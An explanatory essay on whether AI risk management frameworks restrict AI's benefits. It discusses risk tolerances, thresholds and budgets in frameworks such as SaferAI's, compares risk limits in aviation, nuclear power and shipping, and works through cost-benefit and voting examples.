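# Do AI risk management frameworks restrict the benefits of AI?

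## The objection, the reply, and how a risk limit works

An AI risk management framework is a set of procedures for identifying an AI system's risks, judging whether they are acceptable, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible for them. Aviation and nuclear power have used such procedures for decades. Their use in AI is recent and mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves as the most prominent early examples. Thirteen more developers agreed to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

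A complete framework limits the level of risk that a developer may take. When a model exceeds the limit, the developer has to make the model less capable, strengthen its safeguards, or wait. Critics say that this deprives the public of useful systems. Defenders answer that the public can choose the limit, and so can accept more risk in return for more benefit.

### The objection

Testing a model, building safeguards and hiring auditors takes time and money, so some useful systems will arrive late and others will never arrive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this objection in a 2023 manifesto reported by Fortune (2023). "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called it a form of murder when people die because the AI that would have saved them doesn't exist.

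The objection is stronger than it first looks because the people who lose from delay are hard to see. If an AI system gives a patient bad advice, the victim and the date are known, and there is probably a lawsuit. But if a drug reaches pharmacies in 2034 because the model that found it came out two years late, the people who died in 2032 and 2033 never knew that they could have had it. Officials hear from the patient but not from the people who missed the drug, so they probably lean towards caution even when they mean well.

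In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), the interviewer John Collison asked Amodei whether the big AI risk might be that slightly wrong regulation or slower progress deprives people of a great deal of welfare. Amodei replied that members of his own family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding rules but acknowledges that regulating a product can directly reduce its benefits and indirectly discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge such trade-offs.

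Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that safeguards and rules introduced too early can reduce benefits without a matching reduction in harm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Their example is airline deregulation, which brought economic gains and no loss of safety. The example is weaker than it looks, because the American deregulation of 1978 freed fares and routes but left the safety rules for aircraft in place. For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch for harm, and then tighten the safeguards. They make an exception for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, where waiting for the first incident would be too dangerous.

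The philosopher Nick Bostrom has taken the objection furthest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that no option is free of risk, because about 170,000 people die every day and an AI far beyond human ability might cure most of what kills them. He compares developing such an AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but the heart gets worse in the meantime. His argument implies, roughly, that a delay is worthwhile only while safety research lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the wait.

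Much depends on whose lives are counted. The 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, a stance Bostrom has said he would not endorse all things considered. Bostrom (2003) counted future people too, and found that on standard utilitarian assumptions, cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably final) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the 2026 paper as a case for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's two papers reach very different conclusions about delay because they start from different moral premises, and measuring an AI system cannot show which premise is right.

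### The reply

Defenders of risk management say that a framework requires a limit on risk but leaves open how strict the limit must be. A society that wants faster medical progress enough to accept a higher chance of a serious cyberattack can set a looser limit, and developers may then release systems that a more cautious society would hold back.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle decide how much risk society accepts from AI, through democratically legitimate processes. Their model is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. The FAA's limit is less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

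Other writers explicitly consider the benefits. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a paper on AI in cybersecurity from the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that understanding risk tolerance means spelling out which risks are acceptable in pursuit of AI's benefits and who defines them. Shah and colleagues likewise say that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe, guided by its collective tolerance for risk.

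Companies know the technology best, but one reason not to leave the matter to them is that most of the harm would fall on other people. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that if a terrorist develops a bioweapon with an AI system, society at large bears the damage, not the developer. Much of the benefit also goes to other people. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on innovation of all kinds, not just AI, returns at least four dollars to society on average, and the innovator keeps only part of that. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore take some risks that the public would refuse and turn down others that the public would gladly accept.

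In *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, Cass-Beggs argues that a few people in a handful of companies have no legitimate authority to decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. He does not want a general halt. He thinks many kinds of AI need little or no regulation, and that other systems need guardrails that balance risks against benefits.

The reply is logically sound, because someone who thinks a limit is too strict is objecting to its level and can argue for a different one. But the reply only shows that a society could choose a limit that suits it. Lawmakers can also write a rule that leaves no level to choose. According to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, one draft of the European law required developers to reduce the remaining risk of high-risk systems "as far as possible".

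### Four ways to lose a benefit

"Restricting the benefits of AI" covers several quite different losses.

Delay is the easiest to observe. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because the company was unsure the model was safe. Users eventually got the model, so they lost about six months of use.

With restricted use, the model comes out on time, but some people cannot use it for some purposes. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. They also consider removing these capabilities altogether, but warn that this may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can both help and harm. For example, a thief and a bank's own engineer can use the same skill to find a flaw in the bank's software. If a safeguard mistakenly blocks the engineer's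 legitimate request, that is a false refusal.

Safety work can also raise the price of AI. Campos and colleagues want outside auditors, a chief risk officer with a staff, and repeated testing by people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. Customers will probably pay part of the cost. Those with the least money then drop out first, and they may include the people with the most to gain from a cheap tutor or second medical opinion.

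The last loss is the project that a firm never starts because of the expected cost of compliance or the chance that a regulator will reject it. This is the indirect discouragement that Amodei describes. A study that counts delays and refusals will miss it, because no release is delayed and no user is refused.

The stage at which a limit applies matters as much as how strict it is. A limit can block the release of a finished model (deployment) or stop the work of making one (development). Amodei proposes a deployment limit. After a qualified third party tests a model, the government could block its release if it presents unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Campos and colleagues go further and would pause development itself.

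A limit on deployment will usually restrict AI's benefits less than a limit on development. The developer can still test the model, add a safeguard, or serve a few vetted customers. Pausing development also delays every later model that would have built on this one. The argument for limiting development anyway is that some risks arise before release. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and Campos and colleagues think that developers could lose control of a system while they are still training it.

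### Terms

Six terms recur in arguments about where the limit should be, and people often run them together.

- *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, over some period. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage amounts to an expected loss of $5 million a year.
- *Risk tolerance* is the total level of risk that a society, regulator or company has decided to accept. The FAA's figure of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours expresses one.
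- A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of a given harm, above which an activity may not go ahead unchanged. Campos and colleagues give the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They call this a tolerance, and with only one harm in view the two terms do come to the same thing.
- A *capability threshold* is a level of measured model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, such as a score of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity skill.
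- *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards are in place. If an unprotected model carries a 5% yearly chance of enabling a major attack, and its safeguards remove four-fifths of that chance, the residual risk is 1%.
- *Marginal risk* is what a system adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose a less secure rival already gives hackers the same help. Withholding the safer model then prevents little, because, as Shah and colleagues note, an adversary can switch.

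Marginal counting applies to benefits too. If doctors and programmers can get the same help from the rival, they lose little when one developer waits. So anyone who discounts the risk because a substitute exists should also discount the forgone benefit.

### From a tolerance to a decision

Engineers can make little direct use of a risk tolerance because they cannot directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster. In their framework, Campos and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI try to connect the tolerance to what engineers can measure.

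The process starts with setting a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can instead give a probability for a described scenario, as in the critical-infrastructure example. If no regulator has set a tolerance, the developer should set and document its own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. Campos and colleagues add that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

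The next step is to translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which usually measures what the model can do, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

Analysts find the thresholds by breaking a path to harm into steps and estimating the probability of each. For example, they might ask experts which hacking task a model would have to master to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. A set of such tasks makes a benchmark whose scores can be related to real-world risk. AI Frontiers observes that developers who skip full scenarios underestimate risk if they ignore an attacker's motives, and overestimate it if they ignore the practical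 obstacles that slow everything down in real societies. Overestimating risk delays useful models unnecessarily.

The relation between the three quantities is simple enough to write down. Let *R*(*k*, *c*) be the yearly risk from a model with capability *k* behind safeguards of strength *c*, and let *T* be the tolerance. Risk rises with *k* and falls with *c*, and the rule is

*R*(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*.

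For any *T* and *k*, there is a minimum *c* that satisfies the rule. More generally, setting any two of the three determines the third.

Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The level comes from a scale that grades how hard a model is to steal. They concede that nobody can yet establish such a link between score and damage with much confidence. The example is also incomplete as a rule, because protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to break into computers. The framework has a separate class of control targets for such misuse, such as how often users can prompt a deployed model to violate its restrictions.

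Critics object to the last step. If the developer cannot reach the required safeguard strength, it must stop development until it can.

Suppose the best available safeguards only halve the earlier model's unprotected risk, from 5% to 2.5%. (These numbers are invented.) The developer has to stop if its tolerance is 1%, but may continue with the same model and safeguards if its tolerance is 3%. This example illustrates the defenders' reply, which is correct within the terms of the framework.

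Two admissions in the paper complicate this. Campos and colleagues say that few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks, so *c* is more or less fixed and developers can mainly vary capability. A strict tolerance then caps capability, which is the source of most of the benefits. Better safeguards would raise the cap without any change in tolerance, so spending on safety research can increase the benefits too. They also say that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a developer who meets the control targets has kept risk below the tolerance. If the developer bears the burden of proof and nobody knows how to meet it, even a generous limit could stop a model, and the limit in force would be stricter than the one the public chose.

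### The risk budget

The SaferAI framework accounts for expected benefits most directly through what Campos and colleagues call a risk "budget". Developers may take on risk up to the tolerance and divide it among capabilities. One that wants to focus on coding, which brings a risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, can allot a larger share to cyber misuse. If the tolerance were $10 million in expected damage a year, the developer might allot $7 million to cyber misuse and $3 million to everything else. It would then have to keep the model's other dangerous abilities weaker or guard them more heavily. Experts should advise on the split, considering each capability's expected benefits, the developer's strategic priorities and the model's intended focus.

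This is a sensible way to get more benefit from a fixed amount of risk. It doesn't help decide how large that amount should be, which is what the reply is about. The paper also leaves open whose benefits count, which matters because the developer divides up the risk, and a company has obvious reasons to favor what sells.

### Doing the work before training

Campos and colleagues respond to the charge of delay by arguing that much of the work can be done before the model is finished. Before the final training run begins, a developer can model the risks, set the tolerance, choose both sets of thresholds and start on the safeguards. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and computing power, help to predict which capability thresholds the model will cross. During training and before release, the developer still has to measure the model's capabilities and search for risks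 that the earlier analysis missed.

The paper gives two reasons for working in this order. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, so a developer who starts late will have to wait for it. And people face less commercial pressure to cut corners on safety work months before a release than the week before.

The argument is plausible, but Campos and colleagues report no developer who tried the schedule and give no figure for the days saved. It also depends on forecasts of capability, which are rough. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen that extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. They note that scores on individual tasks are often harder to predict. With an error of that size, a model expected to score 45% on a test could score 65%, passing a 60% threshold before its developer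 has built the safeguards for that level. Early preparation also doesn't help if the necessary safeguard hasn't been invented. For models capable enough to cause serious harm, the framework calls for positive evidence that they will not do so. According to Campos and colleagues, no method had provided strong guarantees of that kind for large language models as of early 2025.

So some loss of benefits will remain even if everyone plans well. Shah and colleagues write that "it is easy to achieve safety if that is the only goal to pursue," since AGI would do no harm if nobody built it. They think not building it would sacrifice too much, and they ask for careful cost-benefit analysis wherever a safeguard would limit the benefits. Neither the objection nor the reply includes the facts this analysis needs: how much is lost to delays, refusals, higher prices and projects that never start; how much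 risk people would accept, and for which benefits, if the choice were theirs; and whether anyone who sets a limit asks them.

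## How an acceptable level of risk can take account of benefits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish between defining a risk limit and applying it. Similarly, a city considers journey times when it sets a speed limit, but a driver who is late for an important meeting must still obey it. Guidance in other industries often tells regulators to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this advice is about applying a limit. They argue that benefits should always count when defining one, and that greater benefits justify a looser limit.

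A risk threshold mentions only likelihood and harm, but it still reflects benefits if the people who set it considered them. Companies have strong incentives to argue that a risk is acceptable after they have measured it. Fixing the limit in advance and keeping benefits out of the later decision makes this harder. But the limit reflects the benefits people expected from a typical system when they set it, and the system awaiting release may be far more or less beneficial.

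### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues looked at risk limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials. They found that regulators set these limits by observing which risks people already take, copying a limit from another industry, or carrying out a cost-benefit analysis.

The reasoning behind observation, which Chauncey Starr applied to technology in 1969, is that people who drive despite the danger must think the trip is worth it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore reviewed the risks of common activities such as driving when it considered nuclear power stations. But drivers choose to drive, and they control the car. People accept higher risks when they feel in control, according to *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability. Final Report, part 1* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European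 Maritime Safety Agency. A limit for AI would cover people who never chose to use it, so a limit based on driving will tend to be too loose.

The most common way to set an acceptable level of risk is to copy an existing one. Many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year, but they agree much less about disasters. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The loosest limit is Britain's for the transport of dangerous substances, and the strictest is Switzerland's for tunnels and fixed installations.

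Spouge and Skjong think it is wrong to copy limits on disaster risk from one industry to another, because industries differ in their benefits to society. Dutch authorities once applied a limit written for industrial plants to the risk that Schiphol airport poses to its neighbours, and the airport exceeded it by a wide margin. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the limit was unsuitable for the airport, not that the airport was unacceptable. That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that the airport is worth its risk.

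Copying a limit is also a problem for the defenders' reply, which depends on a society considering what it wants before it chooses a limit. A regulator who adopts one in a million because others use it hasn't asked the public what it wants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consulted the public and compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity, so its limit at least took account of an industry with similar benefits.

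Few regulators have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and the main exception is in shipping. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need one anyway, because there may be no industry with comparable benefits from which to copy an acceptable level of risk.

### Limits in the air, at power stations and at sea

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours takes account of benefits because it applies per hour flown, so a fleet that flies ten times as many hours is allowed ten times as many expected failures. Spouge and Skjong describe a stricter approach at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, which aims to keep the number of accidents from rising however much traffic grows. If flights double, the risk per flight has to halve. European railways use accident rates instead, so total deaths are allowed to rise with traffic.

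An AI regulator would have to make the same choice. A yearly limit per model would allow a model with a billion users no more total risk than a model with a thousand users, whereas a limit per million conversations would allow more total risk as use grows.

The American nuclear rule of 0.1% refers to a fraction of certain other risks that Americans already face, not a probability, as Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *Affirmative safety*. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people each year, a nuclear plant could add at most 5 in 10 million to the yearly risk of someone living nearby. The NRC also requires operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that France's limit on reactor failure is ten times stricter. This supports the defenders, since two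 democracies chose different levels of risk for much the same technology.

Under British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of a safety report for a British reactor design, official guidance treats a risk below the lower limit as important support for the argument that the risk is ALARP.

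To apply ALARP, someone has to decide what a prevented death is worth. Spouge and Skjong recommend about $7 million for shipping, up from $3 million in the criteria they reviewed. At that value, a safety system that costs $10 million and saves two lives is clearly worth buying. If it saves only one, its cost exceeds its benefit, but not grossly, so the operator would probably still have to buy it. The operator could refuse to buy a system that costs $700 million and saves one life. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and say it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

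ALARP takes account of the burden of safeguards, unlike the phrase "as far as possible" in the draft European AI law. For an AI system, that burden should include the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. But ALARP only compares a safeguard's burden with the harm it prevents, so it doesn't show whether the electricity, or the AI system, is worth the residual risk.

British limits also depend partly on who benefits. Workers may face a yearly risk of one in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public. Spouge and Skjong give a similar reason for treating ships' crews differently from people on shore: the crew earn their living from the ship, while people on shore get little or nothing from it.

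Shipping goes furthest in tying the limit to benefits. Let *R* be a ship's yearly revenue and *q* the number of deaths per dollar of revenue in an industry that people consider acceptably safe. The benchmark for the ship's average deaths per year is then

*D* = *q* × *R*.

Spouge and Skjong take *q* from aviation, which has good records and high safety standards. In 2012, 414 people died in airline accidents, and airlines earned $638 billion, about 12% of it from freight. This makes *q* 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of passenger revenue. A ferry with 1,000 passengers sells about $50 million of tickets a year, so its benchmark is 0.037 deaths a year, or one death every 27 years.

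The method then spreads this figure over accidents of different sizes. For the same ferry, the benchmark frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people is 0.005/*N* per year. A frequency more than ten times the benchmark is intolerable, one less than a tenth of it is negligible, and the ALARP range lies in between. An accident that kills 100 or more people is therefore intolerable if it is more likely than once in 2,000 years. The method allows a cruise ship with 4,622 passengers about eleven times the risk of one with 270. Spouge and Skjong warn that if larger ships were not allowed more risk, operators might replace one large ship with several small ones and so increase the total number of deaths.

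Koessler and colleagues object to using revenue to measure benefits because many benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's accounts. Under this formula, an operator that raises its fares also gets a looser limit for the same voyage, and a free AI tutor would be allowed no risk at all. In the shipping example, the aviation benchmark fell from 5.1 to 0.73 deaths per billion dollars between the original calculation, which used data from the 1990s, and the update, but the limit hardly moved because the estimated ticket revenue per ferry passenger rose about sixfold. A regulator could instead estimate benefits directly, for instance in years of healthy life gained. That would be fairer to free products and basic research, but the estimates would be much harder to audit than ticket sales.

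### Harms, costs and errors

Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator who chooses the acceptable level of risk systematically has to make three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how to account for the cost of safeguards, and which of two kinds of error to favor.

The result of weighing harms against benefits depends heavily on which harms and benefits are counted. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only direct harms, such as an attack by someone using the model, and leave out indirect ones, such as jobs lost to AI. They note that the same question arises for benefits. A regulator who leaves out lost jobs because they are indirect should, to be consistent, also leave out the economic growth that follows from cheaper research. Many of the largest benefits people expect from AI are indirect, so counting only direct benefits could make the limit much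 stricter.

If safeguards are expensive, a regulator can raise the limit on acceptable risk, or it can keep the limit fixed and consider cost only when deciding how far to reduce risks below it, as the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle does. Raising the limit preserves more benefits, but it also rewards an industry for failing to invent cheaper safeguards.

Estimates will often be wrong, and a regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can block a safe system and lose the benefit *B*, or release a dangerous one and suffer the harm *H*. If *x* is the probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it is the better bet on average when

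*x* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the regulator should release the system only if it is less than 1% likely to be dangerous. This is why Koessler and colleagues want a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, and they accept that this will block more safe systems.

Some regulators go beyond this and become more cautious per death as accidents get larger. Koessler and colleagues take an example from guidance by ANVS (2020), the Dutch nuclear regulator. An accident that kills 10*N* people may have a yearly probability of at most

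10⁻⁵ / *N*².

The Dutch rule sets a limit of one in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. A rule that treated every death alike would lower the limit in proportion to the number of deaths, so the expected number of deaths would stay at one per 10,000 years for accidents of every size. Under the Dutch rule, the expected number falls to one per 100,000 years for accidents that kill 100 people, and one per million years for accidents that kill 1,000.

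Spouge and Skjong doubt that the public wants this. They cite surveys in which people gave no extra weight to rare accidents with many deaths, once the surveys removed factors such as blame and lack of control. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that limits on large accidents tend to produce more deaths overall than plain cost-benefit analysis, because money spent on preventing rare disasters can't be spent on preventing common accidents. One can still defend extra caution for AI on the ground that a society recovers more easily from a thousand separate accidents than from one collapse. But if an AI regulator adopted the Dutch formula unchanged, a catastrophe that killed a million people would need a yearly probability below one in a million billion, which nobody could demonstrate for any technology.

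### Two systems and one cap

Koessler and colleagues show that benefits can influence a limit, but the limit may not sort good systems from bad ones. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a regulator caps its yearly probability at one in 10,000 for each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $50 million |
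| Yearly benefit | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Net value | +$4.8 billion | −$40 million |
| Result under the cap | blocked | allowed |

The cap blocks A, which would do a great deal of good, and allows B, which does more harm than good. No single cap can allow A and block B, because A is riskier. Defenders of the cap would answer that society can raise it. A cap of two in 10,000 allows both systems, for a combined net value of $4.76 billion, which is nearly all the value available in this case. But it also allows every other system like B, and 120 of those would cancel out the value of A.

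The reason is clear from the arithmetic. If *p* is the yearly chance of catastrophe, *L* its cost and *b* the yearly benefit, a system is worth having when *b* is greater than *pL*, or

*p* < *b* / *L*.

The right limit therefore depends on the benefit. For A it is one in 200, and for B it is one in 100,000.

Risk aversion does not justify the cap. If a cautious society counted each dollar of catastrophic loss as ten, A would still be worthwhile, as it is for any multiplier below 25, while B is not worthwhile even without a multiplier.

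The example exaggerates the cost of the cap if safeguards are available. Suppose A's developer can meet the cap by halving the risk, at a cost of $300 million a year. Society then pays $300 million to avoid $100 million of expected loss, so the cap costs it $200 million rather than $4.8 billion. The larger loss occurs only when no adequate safeguard exists. ALARP could also deal with B. If a $20 million safeguard would halve B's risk, it would avoid $25 million of expected loss, and the developer would have to buy it. Because B's benefits are only $10 million, the developer would probably drop the project instead.

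### Three possible repairs

A regulator could let the limit on risk rise with the benefit, as in shipping. Aviation's 0.73 deaths per billion dollars of revenue, valued at $7 million per death, amount to an expected loss of about 0.5% of revenue. A's expected loss is 4% of its benefit and B's is 500%. A looks riskier than flying relative to its benefit, but B is 125 times worse than A, and a rule based on this ratio would rank them correctly. The rule would also give every developer a reason to exaggerate its benefits. An independent reviewer would have to check forecasts about medicines and discoveries that don't exist yet, which is probably harder than checking a ferry's ticket sales.

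Developers could also share a risk budget. Campos and colleagues let one developer divide its permitted risk among capabilities, and a regulator could similarly sell shares in a fixed total for a whole industry. A brings 125 times as much benefit as B per unit of risk, so its developer could easily outbid B's. American space regulators have already merged separate limits on a small scale. According to Koessler and colleagues, rocket launches used to face separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, which the regulator replaced with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and very little risk from the other two hazards would have failed before and can now pass, although the permitted total has risen only from 90 to 100 in a million.

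In an auction for AI risk, developers would bid based on what they expect to earn, so a system for basic research could lose to a profitable one that does less good. Somebody would also still have to decide how much risk to auction in total.

The last option is to treat the limit as a trigger for closer review. Koessler and colleagues recommend something like this for now. Crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might then permit or veto the release. A company could also keep a capability threshold unchanged, despite an estimate that the risk is too high, if the capability brings substantial benefits. Under this scheme A would be reviewed, but B would be reviewed only if the regulator also looked at systems below the limit. Review also brings back the problem that fixed limits solve, because a company with a finished model and impatient investors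 has an incentive to find benefits that justify releasing it.

Every fix has drawbacks, but for systems whose benefits differ as widely as A's and B's, a limit that triggers review by a regulator seems better than an absolute cap. A company's review of its own model would offer much less protection.

### Who should choose, and for whom

Norwegian petroleum rules require each offshore operator to set its own limits on acceptable risk. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, examined this practice using expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They concluded that limits set by industry would not in general serve society as a whole, and that the authorities should set any limits that are used.

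For example, suppose the developer of system B is worth $20 billion. A trillion-dollar catastrophe would bankrupt the company, but it can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, compared with a total expected loss of $50 million. Since it earns $10 million a year from B, it would willingly set itself a limit that allows the system.

Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. AI developers have mainly governed themselves.

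A public authority that makes the decision still has to combine what different people want. In return for the same benefits, five citizens might accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of at most 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. If they vote on a limit, they will settle on the middle one, 1 in 10,000, because a majority would oppose any move in either direction. If the authority takes the average, the limit is about 1 in 450. If everyone has a veto, it is 1 in a million. Any of these limits could be called the public's choice, although the loosest is more than 2,000 times the strictest.

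Voting gets harder when there is more than one thing to decide. Suppose three equal groups choose between loose limits for all AI, loose limits for medical AI only, and strict limits for all AI.

- Entrepreneurs prefer loose limits for all, then the medical exception, then strict limits.
- Patients prefer the medical exception, then strict limits, then loose limits for all.
- A third group wants strict limits, but if anyone is to have an exemption it would rather everyone did, so it likes the medical exception least.

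Loose limits for all then beat the medical exception by two groups to one, the medical exception beats strict limits, and strict limits beat loose limits for all. No option is a stable winner, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Legislatures handle such conflicts all the time, so democratic choice is still possible, but there may be no single social preference for a regulator to follow.

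Even a clear majority can impose a risk on people who object to it. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* states the basic principle that other people's activities should not significantly increase the risks of our daily lives without our personal consent. Applied literally to AI, this would give every citizen a veto over any significant risk. In practice, regulators usually protect dissenters by capping the risk to each individual, whatever the benefit to everyone else. The American 0.1% rule does this for people who live near a reactor. Such a cap works less well for AI, where a catastrophe could endanger everyone at once rather than a small group of neighbours.

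Foreigners are harder to include in the decision. The NRC considers people within 50 miles of a nuclear plant, most of whom can vote in American elections. Koessler and colleagues think that a limit for AI may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies sell their models globally and a cyberattack can hit any country. A voter in Kenya has no say over a limit that Congress sets, though she may also gain from the systems it permits. An international agreement could give her government a say. People who aren't born yet can't take part, so they depend on present voters to care about them.

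*The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020) recommends public consultation to establish who benefits from a system and what its unintended consequences might be. This would expose cases in which one group benefits and another bears the risk, and the authority could then require compensation or a stricter risk limit for the second group. But consultation doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

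### Who has to prove that a system is safe

Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", in which regulators choose the limits and developers must prove that they meet them. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, for a major national security risk from cyberattacks, and for widespread loss of control over AI systems. They suggest 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

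The numbers are only examples, and a working rule would need more detail. Wasil and colleagues give no time period, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 per century. They apply the limit to each developer, so ten developers at the limit could together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The limits also don't take account of benefits, although the proposal mentions cost-benefit analysis as one consideration in deciding which risks to prioritise.

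The burden of proof may matter more than the risk limit itself, because developers cannot yet rigorously show that they meet a limit, as Campos and colleagues concede. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, a developer relying on experience alone would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

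Aircraft makers show that they meet a much stricter limit without flying for that long. They measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of their models' parts. Wasil and colleagues hope that studying a model's internal workings will eventually provide it, but acknowledge that as of 2024 this research had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

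The same ignorance is the main objection to risk thresholds in general. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that nobody can list every harm from a general-purpose model in advance, let alone the probability of each. When both are unknown, it says, someone has to weigh the worst outcome of releasing the system against the worst outcome of not releasing it, including the forgone benefits. System A shows the danger of trusting an estimate. Its benefits outweigh its harms if the risk is 2 in 10,000, but it does more harm than good if the true risk is more than 25 times higher. Developers also gain from a low estimate, so errors will tend to understate the risk.

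Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They call the lack of reliable risk estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, so they want the thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. Companies would use rough risk estimates to choose their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those, which they can test. To make it harder to understate the risk, a company could ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

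Leaving out probability also harms users, because a company that ignores the obstacles an attacker faces, such as good public defences, will restrict some models needlessly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds remain the most common test of acceptable risk and often neglect such outside factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, and recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

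### Harms that no benefit can outweigh

All these calculations assume that enough benefit can make up for a harm. Many people reject this for some harms, and might say, for example, that no amount of scientific progress entitles a company to discriminate against job applicants. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw mainly on utilitarian thinking, and that other approaches give more weight to consent, fairness or rights. The AEI post criticises the EU for banning some uses of AI, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, whatever an assessment of the trade-offs would show. Someone who thinks such uses violate a right would consider that a strength.

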